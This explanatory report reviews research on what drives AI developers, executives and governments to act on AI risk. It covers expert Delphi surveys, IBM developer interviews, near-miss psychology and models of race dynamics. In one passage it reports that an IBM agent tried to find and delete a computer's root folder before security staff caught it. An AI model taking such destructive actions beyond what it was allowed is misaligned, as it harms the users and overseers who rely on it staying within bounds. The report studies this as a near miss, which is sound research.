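# What motivates firms, governments and developers to act on AI risk

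## Who can act on AI risk, and how their motives are studied

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm through deliberate misuse, malfunction, and their wider effects on work and society. The companies that build or use these systems can lower the risks, for instance by testing models before release, and governments can require or encourage them to do so. Whether anyone acts depends on what they believe about the danger, what their rivals are doing, what the law requires, and who pays when something goes wrong. Each of these is a *driver*, meaning anything that makes an organisation more or less likely to act on a risk. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have studied drivers for decades, but mostly in older fields such as pollution and industrial accidents, and there is much less direct evidence about AI companies.

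### Actors and actions

A risk mitigation is an observable action that makes harm less likely or less severe. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 of them from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research groups. They range from board oversight to protection for whistleblowers and the staged release of new systems. Mitigations are hard to count because different documents use a term such as "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) for different actions by different people. Knowing that a company "does red teaming" therefore tells us very little unless we also know who attacked what, and when. For this reason, the actions below are ones that a second person could check.

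| Actor | Observable actions |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) | Publish a safety framework, a document saying how the company will test for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them; test a model before release; give outside researchers access to it |
| Deployers (organisations that put AI to use in their own products or work) | Publish an AI policy; release a system to a small group of users first; report incidents |
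| Individual engineers | Record where training data came from; run a safety test; report a concern through an internal channel |
| Executives | Make a named board member answerable for AI risk; postpone a release after a failed test |
| Legislators | Introduce a bill; vote for it; fund a regulator |
| Regulators | Issue a binding standard; inspect a company; impose a fine |

Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, gives OpenAI as an example of a general-purpose developer and JPMorgan, which uses AI to detect fraud, as an example of a deployer. Other companies fall between these roles, either as specialised developers such as Zest AI, whose software helps lenders decide on loans, or as infrastructure providers such as Microsoft's Azure cloud. Thompson's list of American governance bodies includes the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve. One company can hold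 several of these roles at once, and its reasons for acting may differ between them.

Documents are the easiest actions to see from outside, and some have already been counted. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. When OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* reviewed submissions under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme that opened in February 2025, 20 organisations had reported. Among deployers, Thomson Reuters reported, from an analysis of 1,000 companies, that 38% of the American ones had published AI policies.

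### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries which actors should address which risks. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and each member sees the others' ratings and reasons before revising their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The panel covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons development. Experts rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for risks within their own expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163.

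Responsibility here combined an actor's obligation to lead, its skills and resources, and its part in causing the harm. On a five-point scale, the panel gave general-purpose developers a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies much the same. Users and members of the public scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but were rated the most vulnerable, at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. One panel member who disagreed with this division of responsibility compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would end up selling blunt knives. More evidence would not settle that dispute, since it concerns what people owe each other. The single rating does not show whether an expert thought that developers *should* act or only that they *could*.

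The panel then estimated harm over the following five years, with each expert spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of a similar order to something like democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations, and the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (a model's capacity for things like deception or cyberattack) from 21.5% to 12%, and from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. The estimate for unsafe competition between developers fell the most,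 from about 17% to 7%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but at least one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so a direct comparison would be unfair. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also cautions that the 24 percentages cannot be added together because the categories overlap.

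The drop between the two scenarios needs even more careful interpretation. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so each expert may have imagined a different package of policies. A risk that starts high also has more room to fall. The researchers did not ask the panel which mitigations work. Only nine of the 227 members with a reported employer type came from frontier AI companies, so the panel also had limited inside knowledge of how such companies make decisions.

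### Why private motives fall short

The panel believed that cost-effective measures would nearly halve some of the gravest risks, but companies may not take them unprompted, because a measure can be cost-effective for society and still lose money for the company that pays for it. Economists call the cause of this mismatch an *externality*, a cost that a decision imposes on people other than those who made it.

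Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. Another round of testing and repair would cost $10 million, including the cost of delay, and would cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce expected harm from $50 million to $25 million, so society would avoid $25 million of expected harm for $10 million. But if the company would bear only a fifth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected saving would be $5 million, half of what the testing and repair cost, and a company that considers only its own finances would skip them.

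Written generally, the test pays for the company only if

*s* × Δ*p* × *H* > *c*

where *s* is the share of the harm that the company bears, Δ*p* the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *c* the cost of the mitigation. In the example the company would need to bear more than 40% of the harm before testing paid. The numbers are invented, but the inequality is a handy way to see where different drivers act. Courts and insurers can raise *s*. Cheaper testing tools lower *c*, while a close rival raises it, because each week of delay then loses more customers. And an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary will put Δ*p* near zero whatever the true figure is.

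The Delphi researchers similarly argue that a frontier developer that slows down to restrict a dangerous capability bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while everyone benefits. In a chart of the panel's ratings, Thompson labels the combination of high responsibility and low vulnerability "Underinvestment?". The question mark is warranted, because the panel rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through liability, reputation and regulation. So *s* is above zero, but a rating on a five-point scale doesn't show how far above. Some executives also care about harm to strangers for its own sake, which the inequality leaves out.

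### Capability, opportunity and motivation

The inequality's second weakness is that it treats a company as a single decision-maker making a calculation. Behavioural scientists start from the person who has to carry out the action. In *The behaviour change wheel*, Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) proposed the COM-B model, in which a behaviour (B) needs capability, opportunity and motivation. They took it partly from a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists and partly from American criminal law, where a prosecutor has to show means, opportunity and motive.

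*Capability* is a person's physical and psychological capacity to perform a behaviour, including knowledge and skill. If no one on a team knows biology, an engineer there cannot judge whether an AI model would help somebody make a pathogen. *Opportunity* covers everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. A team that includes a biologist may still run no test because the launch is in two days or because colleagues treat such tests as a nuisance. *Motivation* means all the mental processes that direct behaviour. This definition is broader than the economist's because it includes habit and emotion as well as calculation. A team with the skill and the time may skip the test because its bonus depends on shipping, or because it has never run one.

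The components affect each other. A person who acquires a skill may become keener to use it, and running a test once makes the next one easier. Effort aimed at the wrong component can be wasted. A fine targets motivation, so it doesn't help a team that lacks a biologist unless it leads someone to hire one. *Behavior Matters* (2024), which applies COM-B and related theories to data scientists, identifies motivation as the shortfall in its machine-learning example, where practitioners need more reason to check the wider effects of the models they deploy. Another team could have a different shortfall, so someone would need to assess that team separately.

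The evidence supporting COM-B is modest. Michie and colleagues developed the wider framework that includes it from a review of 19 earlier frameworks, and showed that people could use the new framework reliably to classify English policies on smoking and obesity. They left it to later research to test whether interventions designed with the framework work better.

Strictly, the definitions also apply only to individuals. A company has no habits or feelings, and what looks like a single decision, such as postponing a release, is a series of acts by different people under rules that some of them wrote. An engineer reports a failed test, a manager passes the report on, and an executive with the authority to stop the launch does so. The company's rules are part of the engineer's surroundings, since they determine how much time a test gets and whether anyone rewards it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues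 (2026) note in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, for instance, that some companies have made safety documentation part of employees' performance targets. Writing those rules is itself a behaviour, which depends on the executive's own capability, opportunity and motivation. A company can therefore release an untested model despite its engineers' worries if none of them has the power to stop it. It may also test thoroughly when its engineers are indifferent, because the release form requires a signature.

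### What different kinds of evidence can show

A driver works if it causes an organisation to act differently than it otherwise would have. Showing this requires a comparison, which is hard to find because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a new law tends to reach all of them at once, leaving no similar company unaffected. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two ran controlled experiments.

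Controlled experiments provide the strongest evidence for causal claims, followed roughly by natural experiments, then laboratory games and interviews, then scorecards of public documents. Evidence from other industries can be of any of these kinds, but it is somewhat weaker when applied to AI.

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for one group of organisations but not for a similar group. For example, after the United Kingdom required its listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Attributing this difference to the requirement assumes that emissions from the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Most AI rules are too recent for this kind of comparison.

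Laboratory games give researchers control that no regulator has, but the participants only play the role of AI companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose in each round between a Safe move, worth one step forward, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no detectable difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices either.

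The finding in the title, that players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and also after their opponent had done so, came from a later, exploratory analysis. The experimenters did not assign players to fall behind. Players got there partly through their own earlier choices, so the link between being behind and choosing Unsafe is a correlation, even though it comes from a laboratory experiment. It is also fragile, because where both players had just moved safely, the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant by the usual threshold in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

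In interviews, engineers and managers can describe what happened after a test failed and in what order, which makes interviews the best source of ideas about how a driver works. They provide only weak evidence that it works, since people misremember or flatter their own motives and there is seldom a comparison group. The interview studies in the review averaged 27 participants each. About 80% of all the studies included people from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

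Scorecards grade or count what companies make public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on a set of indicators with the help of an independent review panel. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues coded 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32% of the top hundred acknowledged no AI risk. Such a count shows what companies publish, but not why. It may also mislead readers about what companies do, since a company can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The second case is one form of *symbolic compliance*, which means adopting the documents and offices that a rule requires without changing the practice it was meant to change. The *Unmitigated?* sample also leaves out several frontier developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Scorecards are probably most useful when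 researchers repeat them every year, because the results can then serve as the outcome measure for a natural experiment.

Findings from another industry apply to AI only to the extent that the two cases are alike. Emissions are reported in tonnes, so investors can compare companies and managers can see whether they have improved. There is no comparable unit for the risk that a new model will help somebody carry out an attack. The British result is therefore decent evidence that a duty to publish can change what companies do, but its 8% figure is no basis for predicting the size of the effect on AI companies.

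## How developers and executives notice and rank AI risks

A disclosure rule or a fine changes what a company does only if somebody there notices the risk and thinks it is worth their time. Developers are usually in the best position to notice because they build and test the products, while executives decide whether to spend money or delay a launch. Researchers have interviewed many developers about this but know much less about executives, and most of the relevant evidence on executives comes from psychology experiments and spaceflight.

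### What 35 developers at IBM ranked first

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them were building AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal and have access to tools such as a database or a search engine. One team's agent answered questions about credit cards, and another's responded to alerts from computer systems and tried to fix the cause.

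Before the interview, each developer read a list of eight principles, such as fairness and accountability, and picked the three that caused most concern for their own product. The researchers had attached specific risks to each principle, and the developer rated how relevant those risks were. The researchers then drew five of the relevant risks at random. During the interview, which lasted about an hour, the developer ranked the five by importance and explained the choices at the top and bottom. The developer then mapped out the causes and consequences of one risk that the team had tried to reduce, along with the team's controls.

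| What raised a risk's priority | Developers (of 35) | What held back action | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would do its task badly | 14 | Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Users would distrust or abandon it | 13 | Unclear ownership of the risk | 15 |
| It would fail seriously after launch | 12 | Loss of performance | 12 |
| The company would break a regulation | 11 | Competing business priorities | 10 |
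| Clients or current business goals made it urgent | 9 | Time pressure | 9 |

Each number is a count of the people who raised that theme while talking, so the difference between 14 and 11 means very little. Developers who mentioned regulation were often thinking of the European Union's AI Act or its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Fourteen developers also considered how far they trusted the system they had built. One ranked a common type of error last because the team's agents, running on larger models, "don't hallucinate anymore". Nine considered how hard a risk would be to fix, and they tended to rank it higher if nobody knew how to fix it and lower if the fix was easy. A risk can therefore stay at the top of a list for months because no one can do anything about it. This is compatible with costly mitigations being less likely to happen, because the researchers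 had asked which risks mattered most, not what the team would work on next.

Engineering work, the most common obstacle, continues after launch. Each safeguard adds code to an already complicated system, and somebody has to update it as attackers find new methods. Ownership was a problem because one agent often combines parts from several teams. One developer found a security hole in another team's tool that the agent relied on, but fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to work around it. Another, who worked on a banking product, described regulatory matters as the organisation's responsibility and "not really my concern".

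Performance suffers because the easiest way to make an agent safer is to let it do less. Fifteen developers had restricted how freely their agents could adapt to new situations, and one team had made its agent follow a fixed workflow instead of choosing its own steps. Seventeen worried that their safeguards were unreliable, often because the safeguard was a second AI model checking the first. In COM-B terms, these last problems concern capability and opportunity more than motivation, so a bonus for safety work would not solve them.

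### Why risks to the product came before risks to society

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider harms such as job losses. They attribute this to how companies look for risks. When an agent gives wrong answers, a test fails or a client complains, and somebody has to respond. But no test detects that the agent has put a clerk at another company out of work, and nobody on the team is assigned to count such losses. A developer may know this could happen and still have no meeting or form in which to raise it. Another, more awkward reason for ranking job losses low may be that clients are often paying for the agent to do work that people used to do.

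The study's design also pushed the rankings in this direction. The researchers told developers to rank the risks by importance "for this particular AI agent", which invites an answer about the product. Developers also had to choose their five risks from the three principles they had already picked. Only three of the 35 had picked human, social and environmental wellbeing, the principle that covered jobs, the environment and people's ability to make their own choices, so the other 32 could not rank those risks. Of the three who could, one ranked job losses, in fourth place, and all ranked environmental damage fourth or fifth. One of them, who was building an agent for healthcare, ranked the loss of human agency first.

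The questionnaire is therefore the better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. When developers had to choose three concerns out of eight, 32 of them left out the only one explicitly about society, and 33 left out fairness. The public would probably have chosen differently. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the leading worries about AI.

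Sixteen developers included a leak of confidential information among their five risks, and 13 of them put it first. A leak harms people outside the company, as unemployment does, but clients ask about leaks before they buy, and the GDPR makes leaks expensive. So the developers did give high priority to some harms to outsiders, namely those IBM would have to pay for. The company's share of the harm, *s*, is much higher for a leak than for a lost job.

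The interviewees all worked at IBM, which has an internal ethics board and many business clients, so developers elsewhere may think differently. The researchers recruited only people who had already worked on reducing risks, so the average developer probably pays less attention to risks. They asked developers about their decisions but didn't check whether the teams behaved as described. The three people who coded the transcripts also worked for IBM at the time, although they discussed their categories with colleagues outside the company. The participants were making products with existing models, which is very different from deciding whether to release a new frontier model.

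### More awareness, but little time or training

Studies of other companies describe similar obstacles. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and distinguished between awareness that problems such as bias or poor transparency exist and matter, knowledge of how to deal with them, and the value people place on dealing with them when doing so competes with speed or accuracy. Of these, awareness has improved the most.

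In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, even developers with no formal responsibility for these issues usually called them important. The most convincing comparison is by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and heard that the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Oldfield and colleagues found a similar change between a 2019 study and their own 2024 survey, but the participants were different. Developers in any of these studies may also have become better at giving the answer an interviewer hopes for.

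Job titles and procedures have also changed, and they are easier to check than opinions. Early studies of fairness testing describe volunteers who found a bias by accident or started looking after a casual conversation at work. Some companies told staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, rather than look for harmful bias. Since 2023, researchers have found dedicated roles, regular testing procedures, and teams that check for bias while still choosing their data.

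Regulation appears to have shaped what developers notice. European practitioners were consistently more aware of AI risks than others, and many traced this to the GDPR. Privacy, which has the most established law behind it, ranked first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank several concerns. Fairness and transparency ranked near the top in two of those surveys and lower in the other two. In the United States and the United Kingdom, practitioners more often first heard of these risks through company policy or public debate. Australians cited their government's voluntary AI ethics principles, so a rule may not need legal force to attract attention.

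This evidence relies on people's memories of where their ideas came from, and privacy law isn't the only difference between European countries and others. German practitioners, for example, also credited their country's tradition of works councils. Knowing about a rule also doesn't guarantee that a company will do much about it. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination law has applied for years, Deng and colleagues found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

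More than 120 of the 161 papers report gaps in knowledge or training, including among people whose job is to make AI systems fairer or safer. Because of these gaps, people can be falsely reassured by a test they don't understand, even though a scorecard would count the test as done. Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists trust charts they did not fully understand and use them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Balayn and colleagues saw practitioners run every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what each one meant, then justify the model with the ones they picked.

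Lack of support from management comes up just as often, in more than 120 papers. People who work on responsible AI (the usual name in industry for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety) typically have to fit into a schedule and budget that a product team has already set. Leaders resist their work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have the hardest time, because a small company close to running out of cash has little time to check for bias. Some practitioners burn out and others move to projects with better resources, which leaves fewer people to raise later concerns.

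Practitioners described four ways to get more support from their managers: making the work quicker, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and citing regulation. Regulation seemed to help even before it took effect, because companies that expected new rules began writing policies and hiring staff. A manager persuaded by profit, however, may stop supporting safety work when it is no longer profitable. These are practitioners' views of what works, not experimental results.

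Deng and colleagues also note that most of the research concerns older, predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. They call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may produce different problems.

### How executives judge rare disasters

A developer who takes a worry about a severe risk to an executive is usually asking for a judgement about something that has never happened, and experience is a poor guide to such risks. Suppose that each release of a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but an executive believes the chance is 0.1%. The chance of 50 releases without a disaster is 61% (0.99 to the power of 50), whereas it would be 95% if the executive were right. A clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the executive is right as if the true risk is ten times higher. This is weak evidence for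 the lower estimate, but an executive who has lived through 50 uneventful releases may give it too much weight.

When the evidence is this inconclusive, preferences can influence beliefs more. *Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to search for, and too easily accept, arguments for a conclusion one already wants to reach. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that it may help explain why some people pursue very powerful AI agents without strong evidence that the agents will be safe. Possible motives include money, the desire for power and the wish to see oneself as doing good. The last two might affect even an executive with no shares in the company.

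This is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues offer it as a possibility and did not measure it. The research they cite, by Kunda in 1990, is about people in general. The argument also applies to almost anyone, including researchers who warn about AI, since they have reputations and funding to protect too. Testing it would require something like comparing the risk estimates of equally informed people with and without a financial stake. The IBM interviews don't provide this evidence, because although developers there gave a risk lower priority when they trusted their own system, their trust may have been justified.

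*Overoptimism* means believing that things will go better than the evidence supports, and people can be overoptimistic without any ulterior motive. It can affect an industry even when the average executive is realistic. If five companies could each release a similar system, and each honestly estimated the danger, with some guessing too high and others too low, the company with the lowest estimate would be the most likely to release first. Its estimate would probably be too low. This could happen even if none of the executives especially liked taking risks, which fits with Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that players' general taste for risk did not predict how they behaved in a simulated AI race.

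No one has measured whether executives at AI companies are overoptimistic about severe risks. Researchers would have to compare the executives' predictions with what happened, and for a disaster with odds of one in a hundred or less, they would have almost nothing to compare for years. A more practical test would use smaller, more frequent events, such as how often a safeguard fails in its first month or how long a repair takes. Wrong predictions about those events would not prove that an executive is wrong about catastrophes, but they would be a reason to doubt the executive's confidence.

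### When a narrow escape looks like success

The best-tested bias of this kind concerns near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define these as events in which chance helped avert failure. They argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but learn less easily from near misses, because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. A near miss can lower felt risk without changing calculated risk, so a manager may still accept the official probability of an accident but fear the accident less.

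Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect risk-taking by having students run the daily operation of a wheeled vehicle in a computer simulation, with payoffs that depended on their performance. The students could look up estimates of how much damage the wheels would suffer. Two groups had the same information, including data on past failures, except that one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices.

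Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the work to natural hazards such as hurricanes. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. A guide from AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, called *interpreting near misses*, uses this research to compare two ways of describing a near miss. People who hear that good work prevented the accident take substantially fewer precautions afterwards, while those who hear that only luck prevented it take about as many as people who have heard of no near miss.

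One proposed explanation is base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to the details of a particular case and too little to how often such things go wrong. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (2021) builds on this idea in four further studies. It predicts that people who focus on the concrete details of an event will be more prone to this error than people who think about the event in broader terms.

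Some reassurance after a near miss is rational, but a near miss can also be a reason to worry more overall. In an invented example, a manager thinks that a serious flaw that reaches users leads to disaster either 10% or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. A flaw then reaches users without causing disaster. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the manager's average estimate should fall from 30% to about 24%. But the manager has also learned that serious flaws do reach users. If this raises the manager's estimate of how often they do so from 1% of releases to 5%, the estimated chance of disaster per release rises from 0.3% to 1.2%. The manager should then be four times as worried as before, but someone who notices only the lucky outcome will be less worried. The result would be different if a reliable safeguard, rather than luck, had prevented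 the harm.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Madsen that adds some evidence from a real organisation. When NASA's leaders backed up their talk about safety and stressed the importance of a project, staff recorded near misses better and used them to improve operations. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam damaged it during launch, flew in a period when staff were reporting few near misses. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster. If this happens often enough, people can come to accept a known fault as normal, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. NASA's periods of good and bad reporting probably differed in other ways too, such as budgets and staff, so this field research is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

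Researchers have not tested the near-miss effect in AI companies, but near misses do happen there. At IBM, the cybersecurity team caught an agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds all the other files on a computer. A manager could see this as proof that the security team does its job, or as a warning about what the agent might do on an unmonitored machine. The experiments with students give some reason to expect the first interpretation, but they don't show how strong the effect would be among people who build such systems professionally and have seen many of them fail.

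### What companies that use AI report

Many companies that deploy AI apparently have no procedure for recording near misses, and they can't learn from a near miss that no one records. BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in seven countries. Only 32% said their organisation had a process for logging problems with AI tools, and 29% said it had one for managing AI incidents. The share who said AI had already been a source of risk or weakness for their business was also 32%.

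BSI is the United Kingdom's national standards body. It also sells standards and certification, including certification to an international standard for managing AI, so it benefits when companies feel unprepared. This doesn't justify rejecting its figures, but its interpretation of them deserves close scrutiny. BSI compares the August results with a survey from February of the same year and warns that companies' ability to manage AI risks appears to be declining.

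| What business leaders said | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks are part of our wider compliance duties | 60% | 49% |
| I know which data sources we use to train or deploy AI | 35% | 28% |
| Formal processes control our use of AI | 15% | 47% |
| We use voluntary codes of practice | 19% | 34% |

BSI's warning rests mainly on the first row. A fall of 11 percentage points is too large to be chance alone with samples of this size. But the February survey included India, and the August one did not. If all eight countries had equal weight in February and every Indian respondent had said yes, the average for the other seven would have been about 54%. India could therefore explain up to half of the fall. The two surveys may also have reached people in different kinds of jobs, because the February one covered 8,911 professionals, only some of whom were senior decision-makers.

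The third row is a stronger reason for caution. A tripling in six months of the share of companies with formal processes for AI is implausible, so the change probably partly reflects who answered or how they understood the question. If so, the fall in the first row could have the same cause. Even a real fall might be harmless. A company that sets up a separate process for AI may stop treating AI as part of its general compliance work. Its leaders would then change their answer in the first row from "yes" to "no", even though they were managing the risk better than before.

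The August figures are more useful as a snapshot. Of all the companies, 24% had a programme for governing AI, compared with 34% of those with at least 250 employees. Thirty per cent had a formal way to assess where AI might be creating new weaknesses. While 57% of leaders said their whole organisation had the skills to use AI effectively, 34% had a dedicated training programme. This looks like overoptimism, as BSI suggests, but the survey did not test anyone's skills, so some of those leaders may be right about their staff.

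BSI also used software to analyse how 123 multinational companies wrote about AI in their annual reports. Financial companies emphasised risk and security the most, about 25% more than the next sector, and technology companies emphasised them much less. Banks have long faced consumer-protection rules and costly security breaches, so regulation and past losses may have drawn their attention to risk. The difference could also arise because banks' lawyers write more cautious reports.

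## Competition between AI developers

An executive who judges a risk correctly may still not pay to reduce it, because a rival that skips the expense could launch first. *Race dynamics* are situations in which each competitor gains by moving faster than the others, even if all would prefer to move more carefully. Theorists can work out exactly when a race should lead companies to cut testing, but there is much less evidence about how often AI companies do so or whether they could agree to stop.

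### A race between two firms

Suppose two equally able firms are competing for a prize worth *B*, such as the profits from a new kind of model. Each can test carefully or cut its testing. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one cuts its testing, it wins with probability 0.75, because it can launch sooner. Careful firms have no accidents, but a winner that cut its testing has one with probability *r*, in which case nobody gets the prize.

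If *r* is 0.2, a firm that cuts its testing against a careful rival can expect 0.75 × 0.8 × *B*, or 0.6*B*. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Payoff to the firm | Rival tests carefully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests carefully | 0.5*B* | 0.25*B* |
| Firm cuts testing | 0.6*B* | 0.4*B* |

Each firm does better by cutting its testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut testing and expect 0.4*B* each, when they could have expected 0.5*B* each by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to be careful would not help unless someone could enforce them, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

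A higher risk of accidents can remove the incentive to cut. Against a careful rival, a firm gains by cutting only if *r* is below 1/3 (0.75(1 − *r*) > 0.5). Against a rival that is cutting, it gains if *r* is below 1/2 (0.5(1 − *r*) > 0.25). Between 1/3 and 1/2, each firm does best by matching the other. At *r* = 0.4, for example, two careful firms get 0.5*B* each and a lone cutter gets only 0.45*B*, so neither has a reason to cut first. But if both are already cutting, they get 0.3*B* each, and a firm that became careful on its own would drop to 0.25*B*.

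In this middle range, credible assurance that its rival is testing carefully could be enough to get a firm to do the same, without any fine. The firm needs less assurance as *r* rises. It should test carefully if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing so is above 86% when *r* is 0.35, above 50% when *r* is 0.4, and above 22% when *r* is 0.45. But an executive who underestimates the danger, putting *r* at 0.2 when it is really 0.4, will cut testing even with a trustworthy rival.

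The example leaves out harm to outsiders, since *r* is only the chance that the firm loses its own prize. Suppose an accident also did 2*B* of damage to outsiders. At *r* = 0.2, if both firms cut their testing, the expected loss to outsiders would be 0.4*B*, but the table would stay the same. If the winner had to pay for that damage, cutting against a careful rival would be worth 0.3*B* instead of 0.6*B*, and both firms would test carefully whatever the other did.

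### When more rivals or more information add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

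In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of one in *n* with *n* teams, lowering its safety adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team is less careful when it has more rivals or minds losing more. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

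Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is 2, differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions. With these values, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
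|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities usually adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to stand a chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But with two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, disaster is less likely when teams know everyone's capability (67%) than when they know only their own (78%). Extra teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

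*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers as imitating whoever is doing well rather than calculating their best move. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and advance at speed 1, while unsafe ones advance at a higher speed *s* but may lose everything in a setback, with probability *p*. In a short race for a very large prize, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is more than 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is more than 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against another safe one and almost nothing against an unsafe one.

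When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, all teams end up developing unsafely, although they would all do better if they developed safely. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and found that it grows with the number of teams, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. Below 33%, all teams do better in the model if they develop unsafely, because faster progress counts as a benefit.

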